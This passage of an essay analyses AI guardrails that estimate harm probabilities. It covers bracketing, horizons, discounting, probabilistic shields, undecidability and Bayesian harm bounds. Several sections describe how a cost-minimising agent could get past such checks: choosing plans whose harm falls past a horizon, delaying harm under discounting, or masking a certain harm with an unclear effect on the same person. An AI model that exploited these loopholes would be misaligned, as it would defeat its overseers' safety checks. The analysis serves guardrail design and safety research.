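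DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, raised this problem in 2025. A donor might be confident that bednets save lives but clueless about their other effects. The same donor could be equally confident that the nets make one particular happy future less likely, but clueless about the rest. Without a reason to prefer one way of dividing the effects, bracketing can support either donating or not donating.

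In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, an essayist writing as Impartial Partially (2026) replies that effects should be grouped by individual person. On this view, we should consider everything an option might do to a person, early or late, before asking whether it is better for them. This rules out setting aside "the long run" as a block. It also gives the grouping a moral basis, since people are the ones who can object to what others do to them. In the case above, Ann can object to B, while neither Bob nor Carla has a clear objection to A. The essay therefore accepts the bottom-up verdict and rejects statewise dominance.

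However, Bob and Carla could easily agree beforehand to share whatever either of them received. Each would then expect 5 from A and 10 from B, so both would clearly prefer B, and bottom-up bracketing would switch to it. It is hard to believe that a private agreement to share should decide which option does more good when it doesn't change the total from either option.

People whose existence depends on the choice also pose a problem. In a comment on the essay, Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the paper, imagines that Alice will have a happy life if we choose A and will never exist if we choose B. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, A is better for Alice, so she stays in the estimate. So do vast numbers of other possible people, some better off under A and others under B, and the total becomes unclear again. Impartial Partially expresses doubt that people who never exist have any level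 of welfare, but maintains that we would still have a reason not to create a life of terrible suffering. Michael St Jules, another commenter, expects each option to be better for huge numbers of possible people, so the procedure would rarely give guidance unless we match people across futures.

Bracketing by regions of space and time instead of by person would avoid this problem, because the same regions exist whatever we do. But Clifton admits that regions don't seem to matter morally. So if a guardrail brackets person by person, the births that follow from deleting log files could leave it without an answer, even though the simpler argument from symmetry deals with them.

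### Simple rules for ordinary decisions

One can also ignore long-run effects when deciding without denying that they matter most. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish the question of what to do from that of how to decide what to do. The time someone gets up may affect the distant future, for example by changing how much work they get done. But modelling those effects would take years, far longer than the person has to decide.

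They consider three decisions. A person with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed long-run models. A person with $500 should pass the decision to a larger organisation or, failing that, use a much rougher model. A person deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and think only about the short term.

Part of the case for simple rules is that they save effort. The more surprising part is that using less information can make predictions more accurate. In statistics, the expected error of a model's predictions (measured as a squared error) breaks down as

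expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in the same direction, and variance is how much a model's predictions change when one fits it to different data. A model that predicts how many miles a car will last from the driver's weight as well as the make and design has slightly less bias than one that leaves out the weight, but it also picks up accidental patterns in the data. A simple model with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has a squared error of 5 from these two sources (2² + 1), while a complicated one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 9 has 10 (1² + 9).

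Long-run models are especially prone to this. They need many variables and assumptions that the data don't settle, and some of their inputs, such as the speed of future space travel, are rough estimates. Nobody can test the results. Thorstad and Mogensen conclude that adding a quick guess about the far future to an everyday decision will probably not improve it.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why rules that work well locally should also work at the scale of the long-run future. Statisticians can confirm that leaving out the driver's weight improves their predictions by checking them against cars that have worn out. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves point out that the usual tools for measuring bias and variance need observed outcomes, and nobody has observed the long-run effects of getting up early. So although there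 is good evidence that simple rules predict next year's audits well, there isn't good evidence that following them improves the next thousand years.

The argument from effort is stronger. A guardrail may have to check thousands of actions a day, and modelling the long-run effects of every file deletion would take far more effort than it was worth. Designers could reserve the full analysis for high-stakes actions, such as synthesising a virus. But they would still need a way to recognise those actions without running it first, and deleting the only record of a crime can look just like routine maintenance.

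### Harm that comes slowly

Asbestos typically causes cancer decades after people breathe it in. A guardrail with a one-year horizon would have approved insulating a school with it, even if its predictions had drawn on everything doctors know today. This objection applies to a fixed horizon but not to a foreseeability test, which would count the cancers because they are well understood. It doesn't apply to bracketing either, because we know that asbestos harms the people who inhale it.

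Cumulative harm, which arose in the 25-step game, is a different problem. If each of 250 log deletions in a year adds 0.0002 to the probability that a fraud goes untraced, each deletion falls below a threshold of 0.02, but the year's total of about 0.05 exceeds it. Using a longer horizon or foreseeing every effect doesn't help, because the predictor can estimate every probability correctly and still approve each deletion. The solution is to assess the whole policy of deleting logs.

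### Harm that moves past the cut-off

A limit that works well on ordinary proposals may fail once an agent starts searching for plans that pass it. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans for clearing disks. Fifty are harmless, 45 do harm within thirty days, and five do harm later. A guardrail that predicts the next thirty days perfectly blocks the 45, and only five of the remaining 55 plans are harmful. But if those five are also the cheapest, because they skip the backup, an agent that minimises cost will choose one of them every time. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the guardrail blocks only the plans whose savings cause harm within thirty days.

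A fixed horizon is the easiest limit to get round by delaying harm, because the cut-off is the same for every plan. Designers can reduce the problem by using an early event, such as the loss of the only copy of a file, to stand for the later harm. A limit based on foreseeability removes the advantage of delay alone, but it rewards plans whose harm the predictor has no evidence about. For example, the predictor has less evidence of harm when an agent plans to delete a file without checking for a second copy than when the agent checks and finds none.

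Bracketing has its own loophole, because an agent could hide a clear harm by adding an unclear effect on the same person. Suppose a plan is certain to leave a supplier 1 unit worse off, and the agent adds a change to the payment system that could leave the same supplier anywhere from 5 units worse off to 5 better off. The supplier's total now ranges from −6 to +4, so bottom-up bracketing drops the supplier from the comparison, including the certain loss.

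### If most of what matters lies in the far future

The most ambitious objection is that any limit leaves out nearly everything of value. Thorstad and Mogensen report that Bostrom gives a 1% credence to larger estimates of the future population, which allow for settling other stars and for minds that run on computers. He therefore calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives. At that rate, a change of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the risk matters as much as one life. The essay *What consequences?* makes a less extreme argument, similar to Greaves's, that charity evaluators leave out most of the impact.

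Including unforeseeable effects in a guardrail's estimate would mostly add noise, multiplied by an enormous number, because no predictor can detect a change in probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A short horizon limits only when the harmful event happens, so the estimate can still cover events that cause enormous losses. Human extinction next month falls within a one-year horizon, for example, and designers can give it a much stricter threshold than a failed audit. The horizon does miss an action that makes extinction more likely fifty years from now.

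Under a foreseeability test, an action's harm to future people would count if the evidence showed the connection. It would also count under bracketing, provided that the action left future people worse off under every probability function in the set. Kollin and colleagues think this is rare, and conclude that bracketing favours actions with clear near-term benefits. Defenders of long-term projects reply that some events, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, would fix the course of history, and that the value of those events isn't in doubt. Kollin and colleagues answer that we can know the value of an event without knowing which actions lead to it. For example, research on dangerous pathogens might prevent a pandemic, but it might also help someone build a weapon.

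*What consequences?* describes a similar case. Injecting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for tens of billions of dollars, which is cheap enough for a small country to try alone. Publicising the idea might lead to a treaty that controls it, or might alert a government that would otherwise never have thought of it.

Foreseeability and bracketing both take people's present ignorance as given. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects to treating that ignorance as permanent. Lewis thinks that many questions about the deep future are extremely hard but not hopeless, and that it is a grave mistake to settle for naive guesses about them while putting great effort into easier questions that matter less. Some of the effects that bracketing sets aside are much easier to study than the deep future. For example, somebody could compare companies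 that let agents delete their logs with companies that don't, to find out whether routinely discarding records hides more fraud than it prevents theft.

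## Mathematics: what happens to a harm probability as the horizon grows

Anything that has happened by the end of this year has also happened by the end of the century. A longer horizon therefore cannot lower the probability that a harmful event H has occurred, and it often raises that probability close to 1.

### Small risks add up

If each of n actions independently has a probability p of causing H, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that H happens at least once is therefore

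1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0001, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a probability of about 0.63 of causing H. The cumulative probability passes a threshold of 0.02 at the 203rd action. To keep it below 0.02 over all 10,000 actions, the designers would have to limit the probability for each action to about 0.000002.

The formula assumes that the actions' risks are independent, which is often false. If all 10,000 actions are safe or unsafe together, depending on whether a backup exists, the probability that at least one causes H may be no higher than 0.0001. If at most one of them can cause H in any run of events, that probability is 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1.

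The total probability also doesn't have to approach 1. If a company's risk is 0.01 this year and halves every year because the company keeps fixing weaknesses, the probability that H ever happens stays below 0.02. If the years are independent, the total probability approaches 1 only if the sum of the yearly probabilities grows without limit, as it does when the risk is constant.

### One action against a background of risk

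Most harms could also happen without the agent. Suppose that major frauds which nobody can trace occur at the company with the log files at a background rate of r = 0.01 a year. Deleting the logs adds a one-off chance e = 0.001 that such a fraud succeeds at once, because one may already be under way. (These numbers are invented.) If the agent abstains, the probability of getting through T years without a fraud is exp(−rT). If it deletes the logs, the company must also escape the one-off chance, so the probability is (1 − e)exp(−rT). The probabilities of at least one fraud are then

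P₀(T) = 1 − exp(−rT) if the agent abstains, and

P₁(T) = 1 − (1 − e)exp(−rT) if it deletes the logs.

The excess harm is the difference between them, e·exp(−rT).

| Horizon | Agent abstains (P₀) | Agent deletes (P₁) | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00995 | 0.01094 | 0.00099 |
| 100 years | 0.63212 | 0.63249 | 0.00037 |
| 1,000 years | 0.99995460 | 0.99995465 | 0.00000005 |

Over 1,000 years, the absolute probability is close to 1 whatever the agent does, so a guardrail that uses it blocks everything. The excess is close to zero, so a guardrail that uses it allows everything. Even an action with a 50% chance of causing a fraud today would have an excess of only 0.00002 over 1,000 years, and nobody would want to approve that. (The difference in log-odds behaves better, levelling off at about 0.001 for the deletion.)

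The excess shrinks because a fraud today and a fraud in 900 years both count as "at least one fraud within T years". The excess counts only cases where the company would otherwise have had no fraud by year T. In the other cases, the company would have had a fraud anyway, and the deletion makes the first one happen sooner.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count deaths from air pollution. Héroux, Brunekreef and colleagues (2016), in *Response to "Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants"*, answer critics of their estimates by separating deaths that pollution brings forward from deaths that would never have happened without it. Everybody dies eventually, so over a whole lifetime the second group is empty. The number of extra deaths is therefore the wrong measure of pollution's harm, and Héroux and colleagues point to years of life lost instead. *The methodology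 of quantitative risk assessment studies* draws a similar distinction and warns that the two ways of counting can give very different results.

If a million companies like this one deleted their logs, about 1,000 would suffer a fraud immediately. If they had kept their logs, about 368 of those 1,000 would have had no fraud over the century, and the other 632 would have had one later.

We can also measure how much an action shortens the average wait for the first fraud. The deletion reduces that wait from 1/r, or 100 years, to 99.9 years, a difference of about 37 days. The action with a 50% chance of immediate fraud shortens it by 50 years. This measure doesn't vanish at long horizons, but it depends heavily on the background rate. If r were 0.0001, the deletion would shorten the wait by ten years, and no one can check a forecast that frauds will stay that rare for thousands of years.

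For harms that can happen repeatedly, a simpler solution is to calculate the expected number of events. That number is rT if the agent abstains and rT + e if it deletes the logs, so the difference is 0.001 at every horizon.

### Harm that arrives later

If the logs matter only for a review in five years, the added chance of 0.001 arises then. The excess is zero at any horizon shorter than five years, about 0.00095 at year five, and then declines along the same curve as before.

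A growing habit of discarding records works differently, because it could raise the yearly rate permanently. Let the increase be 0.00001 a year.

| Horizon | Harm at once | Harm after five years | Permanently higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00099 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| 100 years | 0.00037 | 0.00037 | 0.00037 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00000005 | 0.00000005 | 0.00000045 |

With a one-year horizon, the immediate harm looks about a hundred times as bad as the habit. At 100 years they look equally bad, and at 1,000 years the habit looks ten times as bad as the immediate harm. The horizon can therefore change which of two actions a guardrail ranks as less harmful, even when every predicted probability is correct.

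### Harm before a random stopping time

Instead of fixing a horizon, we can ask how likely H is to happen before some other event that ends the period we care about. For the company, that event might be closing down. If companies like this one close at a rate of s = 0.03 a year, the average wait is 33 years. The probability that a fraud comes before the closure is

r/(r + s) = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

The deletion causes an immediate fraud with probability 0.001, but in a quarter of those cases a fraud would have happened before the closure anyway. The deletion therefore raises the probability of a fraud before the closure by 0.001 × 0.75, or 0.00075.

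This calculation is a form of discounting, which gives later events less weight. A fraud t years from now gets a weight of exp(−0.03t), which is also the probability that the company hasn't closed by then. The weight is 0.97 after one year and 0.05 after a century. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that, for processes that move in steps, discounting is likewise equivalent to adding an independent random deadline and asking whether the process reaches its target first.

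AI researchers usually write the discount as a factor γ, which we can read as the probability of continuing after each step. The expected number of steps is then 1/(1 − γ), or about 33 when γ is 0.97. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls this the effective horizon, and notes that people often mistake discounted problems for problems with no horizon.

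Unlike a fixed horizon, a random deadline has no sharp cut-off for an agent to exploit, but delaying a harm still lowers its added probability. Delaying the deletion's harm by five years reduces its added probability only from 0.00075 to about 0.00061, while delaying it by a century would reduce it to about 0.00001. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when an episode can end early, a discounted objective may favour earlier success even if the overall probability of success is unchanged. For harm, the preference is reversed, so a discounting guardrail favours plans whose harm comes later.

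### What the stopping rate stands for

The choice of discount rate can be a value judgement that later outcomes matter less, or a forecast that something beyond the agent's control will end the process. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes the two.

A rate of 0.03 a year could be a reasonable forecast for a company, and it could be checked against business records. For harm to humanity, the corresponding event would be something like extinction, and the same rate would imply a 95% chance of it within a century. Anyone who uses 0.03 without believing that is choosing to give harm to a person in a hundred years a twentieth of the weight of the same harm today. A much lower rate brings back the problem of the long horizon, because at 0.0001 a year the background probability is 0.99 and the deletion adds only 0.00001.

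Sometimes the reason for discounting is purely technical. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount because repeated updates to the safety estimates are not guaranteed to converge without one. A guardrail's designers could easily end up using a discount rate that someone chose so that an algorithm would converge.

The forecast also has to be independent of what the agent does. If an action doubled the rate at which the company closes, to 0.06, the probability of a fraud before closure would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. The action would look safer because the company would be likely to close sooner. The designers would have to count the closure as a harm too, or use a stopping event that the agent can't influence.

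People are rarely sure of the rate, and their uncertainty makes the distant future count for more. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the weight for an unknown constant rate that follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities. The weight after t years is

1/(1 + t/β)^α,

where α and β describe the distribution and the average rate is α/β. With α = 1 and an average of 0.03, the weight after 100 years is 0.25 instead of 0.05. After 300 years it is 0.1 instead of 0.0001. A company that has survived for a century probably had a low closure rate all along, so its chance of surviving another is better than the average rate suggests.

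### Shields that look a few steps ahead

Engineers who build safety checks for learning agents often choose a short fixed horizon. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state. A shield is a safety check that uses such a model.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues calculate how low the agent could still keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state after each action. The shield allows an action if δ times its probability is no higher than the safest available action's, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action's probability is 0.02, the shield allows actions with probabilities up to 0.04. Because the comparison is relative, the shield always allows at least one action,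 even when every action is dangerous.

Their main test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots while ghosts give chase, and "unsafe" means that a ghost catches the player. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Jansen and colleagues give three reasons for a finite horizon:

- Over an infinite horizon, the probability of a violation "is often one".
- The model is only an approximation, and its errors accumulate.
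- A short horizon leaves far fewer states to check.

The first reason holds for their game, but partly because of how they modelled it. They left the dots out of the safety model, which cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². Without dots, the player can never win and leave, so the ghosts have unlimited time to catch the player. If a system can reach permanent safety, the long-run probability of harm may be well below one. But if that probability is one for every action, the shield's relative rule compares 1 with 1 and blocks nothing, much as the excess harm vanished in the fraud model.

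The second reason also holds up to a point. If the model's risk estimate is 0.001 per step and the true risk is 0.002, the probabilities of harm over ten steps are 0.010 and 0.020. After 500 steps they are 0.39 and 0.63, a much larger gap. After 5,000 steps both exceed 0.99 and the gap has almost closed, but by then neither figure helps in choosing an action.

The third reason is practical. A ghost too far away to arrive within ten steps can't affect the result, so the calculation can ignore it. Even so, the largest version of the game took about six hours on a single processor thread.

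Looking ten steps ahead was enough against one ghost, where the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. Against three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. Against four, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its average score. The ghosts could surround the agent after a series of moves that each looked acceptable over the next ten steps.

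A shield of this kind also puts no limit on the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which the limit is 0.1 and the shield allows two actions whose combined risk exceeds it. The second action is acceptable only if the agent has not already taken the first, but the shield keeps no record of past actions.

Keeping a record helps, but no shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. An example with two servers shows why. A fair coin sends an agent to one of them, and each server has one command that certainly destroys data and one that is harmless. The limit on the probability of destruction is 0.5. An agent that would use the destructive command on only one server stays within the limit, but an agent that would use it on both is certain to destroy data. A shield has information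 only about the server where the agent lands, so it can't distinguish these agents. To keep to the limit, it must block the destructive command on at least one server, which interferes with the safe agent that would use the command only there.

Heck and colleagues therefore accept imperfect designs. One adds up the risk taken so far and permits only the safest actions once the risk budget is used up, but its safety guarantee is weak. Another builds a list of permitted histories from logs. It guarantees that the limit holds and becomes more permissive as the list grows, but it can need a very long list.

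### What no program can decide

Even over an infinite horizon, we can calculate the chance that a fixed plan ever reaches a harmful state by solving a set of equations, provided the model has finitely many states and we know all its probabilities. The calculation becomes difficult when the state is hidden and we want to know what the best plan could achieve.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that whether any plan has a probability of success above a given threshold is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly in finite time. Their proof adapts a result about simple machines that change state at random as they read letters. No program can always determine whether some string of letters will leave such a machine in an accepting state with more than a given probability. The letters correspond to actions, so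 a string of letters corresponds to a plan.

The undecidability result applies when the plan has no fixed length limit and the planner has only probabilistic information about the state (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, the later journal version). *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that the problem is undecidable even when the planner observes nothing, which might look like the simplest case.

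Madani and colleagues include problems in which the aim is to avoid certain states, so their result applies to safety. A shield evaluates an action by the safest behaviour that could follow it. If the agent can't observe facts such as whether a backup exists or a fraud is under way, and there is no horizon, no program can always determine whether that behaviour keeps the risk below a threshold. A harm query about one fully specified plan in a finite model avoids this problem.

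Discounting makes an approximate answer possible, though the exact question remains undecidable. With γ = 0.97, everything after step 152 contributes less than 0.01 to the total, so a calculation can stop there.

### Harm and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this result to show that no program can always determine whether another program will harm people.

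The proof assumes that a perfect harm checker exists and derives a contradiction. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I. The harm checker could therefore determine whether T stops on I for every T and I, which Turing proved no program can do.

The proof applies only to a checker that must handle arbitrary programs, on a machine with unlimited memory and no time limit. We can check whether a program does harm within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that long. Real computers also have finite memory, so a program must eventually stop or repeat itself, but with only 300 bits of memory this could take 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 10⁹⁰. Even a very short program can run harmlessly for longer than any test. Alfonseca and colleagues mention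 a machine with five working states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and one with six that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴.

The theorem rules out a checker that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but a guardrail could still block every program it can't clear, including some harmless ones. Software engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, including some for scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would have to be free of such restrictions to be useful against problems like epidemics and climate change. That may be true of the superintelligence, but people can still require it to submit actions in a form they can check, so the proof doesn't establish the title's claim that superintelligence cannot be contained.

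### What a finite horizon restores

If the horizon, the model and the set of actions are all finite, there are finitely many plans, so a program that checks them all will eventually find the answer. A finite horizon also makes it possible to learn from data.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an agent that starts without a model can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after finitely many trials. An agent might have to choose between two maintenance scripts that almost always do nothing. On each run, one has a small probability p of permanently fixing a fault, and the other has the same probability of permanently destroying the data. Until the agent sees one of these results, it can only guess which script is which. The probability of seeing one within N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 0.095 for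 p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000. For any N, p could be small enough to make this probability negligible. Yet if the agent picks the wrong script and runs it forever, it will certainly destroy the data.

Yang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, such a guarantee is possible only for goals whose success or failure is settled within a fixed number of steps. Over a short horizon, a risk too rare to appear in the data is also too rare to matter much. For example, if the risk of harm were 0.001 or more per run, the probability of 3,000 harmless runs under constant conditions would be below 0.05. If we accept 0.001 as an upper limit, the risk over the next 10 runs is at most about 0.01, but over the next 10,000 it could be as high as 0.99995.

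### What it still costs to compute

With a finite horizon the calculation is possible, but it can still take far too long. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* examines how hard it is to calculate the probability that a given plan reaches a given set of states. The calculation is easy if we can list every state. But a server described with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. For such compact descriptions, evaluating even a finite plan is at least as hard as the problems known as NP-complete, for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Plans that can loop indefinitely are even harder to evaluate, as far as anyone knows.

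A longer horizon adds to the computation. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) studies the standard method, which works backwards from the last step. A horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, but the method has to work through all billion steps. The paper shows that, in general, no method can avoid computing time that grows exponentially with the number of digits.

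Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies results like these to moral decisions and, citing Lenman, asks how much of the future an agent would have to predict. If the state is hidden, finding the best plan over a finite horizon is possible in principle, but every known method can take exponential time. Calculating or even approximating probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is also hard, though it is easy when the causes form a simple chain. Combinations of actions add to the difficulty, since ten possible actions can form 1,023 sets, or 9,864,100 plans if the order matters. This makes it harder for a guardrail to compare whole plans, which would otherwise solve several of the problems with checking one step at a time.

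Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible. These results concern the worst case, though, and a guardrail only needs to estimate the probability of harm accurately enough to compare it with a threshold, not find the best possible action. For many ordinary actions, a rough estimate is enough.

Simulating the future many times and counting how often H happens can give a rough estimate of its probability. In the fraud model, reliably detecting the deletion's effect takes enough simulations for the excess to be at least twice its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. With separate simulations for deleting and abstaining, that means about 84,000 runs of each for a one-year horizon, about 14 million for 100 years and about 180 billion for 1,000 years. A simulator can greatly reduce these numbers by using the same background frauds in both sets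 of runs, but nobody can do that with records from real companies.

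## Mathematics: harm bounds and guardrail rules for a Bayesian AI

A simulation estimates the probability of harm under one model of the world, but a Bayesian predictor weighs many models, whose estimates may differ. The cautious committee rule uses the highest of these estimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024, revised 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability.

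### The most cautious plausible theory

The paper treats harm as a variable H that equals 1 if the harmful event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Every theory gives a probability that H = 1, given the action, the context and the data so far. The proofs don't depend on what the event is or when it would happen.

In the easy case, the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like rolls of a single die. Suppose the true theory is on the predictor's list and has a prior above zero. As data accumulate, its posterior approaches 1, so it eventually stays above the posterior of every other theory. From then on, we can use the prediction of whichever theory has the largest posterior × predicted harm. That theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. However, nobody can tell when that point has come.

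An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its data aren't independent like rolls of a die. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 1, and misleading data can push it down, but it is unlikely to fall far. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the posterior ever drops below δ times the theory's prior is at most δ, because 1/posterior never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare 1/posterior to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting level, you could buy now, sell at that level and make money on average.

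The guardrail then needs a shortlist that includes every theory above this floor. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α makes the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

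true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm on the shortlist.

For example, if the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and the designers want this to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The shortlist is always finite. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5, an α of 0.01 allows at most 69 theories, and an α of one in a million allows nearly 700,000. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior.

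### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on the game with ten options and up to 25 steps. Each option has a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An option's average payoff is the number of paying features it has, and actual payoffs vary randomly around that average. The predictor starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally probable theories, one for each possible list. The machine explodes if a payoff exceeds a threshold close to the best option's average in a typical game. Seeking high payoffs therefore makes an agent more likely to cause an explosion, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

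Each guardrail was tested in 10,000 games. With α close to 0, the shortlist was long and the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over all the theories, sometimes a little better or worse.

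Even the "cheating" guardrail, which used the true theory, allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1 per step, because a 0.1 risk at each step can compound to about 0.93 over a game. To limit the risk to 0.1 for the whole game, the threshold per step would have to be about 0.004.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the shortlist's highest estimate was at least the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally probable theories, the theorem guarantees this with probability 1 − 1,024α, which is no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem requires, but this was mostly because of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. This should worry a guardrail's designers, because those are the actions it most needs to catch.

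### Theories that data cannot separate

The data shorten the list of theories only if the theories disagree about something observable. Suppose one theory predicts that 4% of audits fail after a deletion, and another predicts 5%. If the 4% theory is right and starts with a posterior of 0.2, it takes about 3,900 audits on average to raise its posterior to 0.95. If two theories assign the same probability to every observation, the odds between them never change.

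Bengio and colleagues use this fact in an example about records. On one theory, H = 1 means that harm has occurred, and on the other it means that someone has recorded harm. The two theories fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the records fail, the second theory fits better, because the data *are* the records. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the shortlist while the records are accurate, so the guardrail can block an agent's first attempt to delete audit logs if such tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

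A single unlucky observation can also permanently lower the true theory's posterior. Suppose two theories start with equal weight and disagree only about the first observation, to which the true theory gives probability 0.05 and its rival gives probability 1. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.048 and stays there.

This implies that theories that agree about everything observable until 2200 and differ only about what happens later will keep their prior odds until 2200, though Bengio and colleagues don't apply it to the distant future.

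Suppose the harmful event is a collapse of trust in business records after 2200, and that habitually letting agents discard logs might contribute to it. Under one theory, which has a posterior of 0.8, the probability of harm is 0.01. Under the other, which has a posterior of 0.2, it is 0.6. These numbers are invented, and the four-to-one odds between the theories come entirely from the prior.

The average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.128. With α = 0.1, the second theory stays on the shortlist, because 0.2 is more than 0.1 × 1, and the cautious estimate is 0.6. With α = 0.3, the second theory drops out and the estimate is 0.01. If the threshold is 0.05, averaging and the cautious rule with α = 0.1 both block the action, but the cautious rule with α = 0.3 allows it. The "cautious" rule can therefore be much less cautious than averaging. The theorem counts against α = 0.3, because if the second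 theory is true, the guarantee holds only when α is below 0.2. But no data collected before 2200 will show which estimate was closest. The two theories agree about next year's audit, so all three methods give the same number for it.

For such cases, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that averages across theories that fit all past observations equally well, as Bengio and colleagues had recommended in the 2025 plan, and doesn't look for an experiment to separate them. A predictor that doesn't try to experiment on the world is safer, and people can still run the experiments themselves. But an experiment can separate the theories only if they also disagree about something before 2200. If they don't, the average hides a disagreement that philosophers would represent with an imprecise credence.

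Data can also fail to distinguish between theories about the near future if conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two causal models fit every observation of its patients equally well but differ about patients who also take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Under one model, treatment A works for 80% of these patients and treatment B for 20%. Under the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%.

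Bellot and colleagues study what an outsider can infer about an AI's internal model, but the same mathematics applies to a predictor's models of the world. They also prove that if something will change and nobody knows how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Over a century, many things will change in ways that nobody can describe today.

### What else makes the shortlist

The theorem has a more serious problem with long horizons because it requires α to be smaller than the true theory's prior. The Scientist AI's prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, so a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

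The true theory can be extended with a clause such as "deleting log files causes a disaster in 2300". If the clause takes 40 bits, the extended theory fits all the data equally well and has 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one trillionth) of the true theory's posterior, which is still vastly more than α. The extended theory is therefore on the shortlist, and the highest estimate of harm from the deletion is close to 1. Once the true theory's posterior has reached 0.5, the same holds for any clause of up to about 1,000 bits, including "*keeping* log files causes a disaster in 2300". If the harm query covers the year 2300, a guardrail cautious enough for the guarantee to hold blocks everything.

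The paper doesn't make this argument, but its first open problem is closely related. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit an arbitrarily large dataset. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. This would rule out a theory with a clause that predicts a disaster the day after a file is deleted, because somebody could delete a file and see that no disaster follows. It couldn't rule out a theory whose clause predicts the disaster in 2300, because nobody can test that prediction before then.

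### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 paper, focuses on the assumption that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. To check this for a system that acts in open-ended settings, we would have to show that its model of the world is adequate, and if we could show that, we would hardly need the guarantee. The critique adds that no weaker version of the bound applies when the assumption fails.

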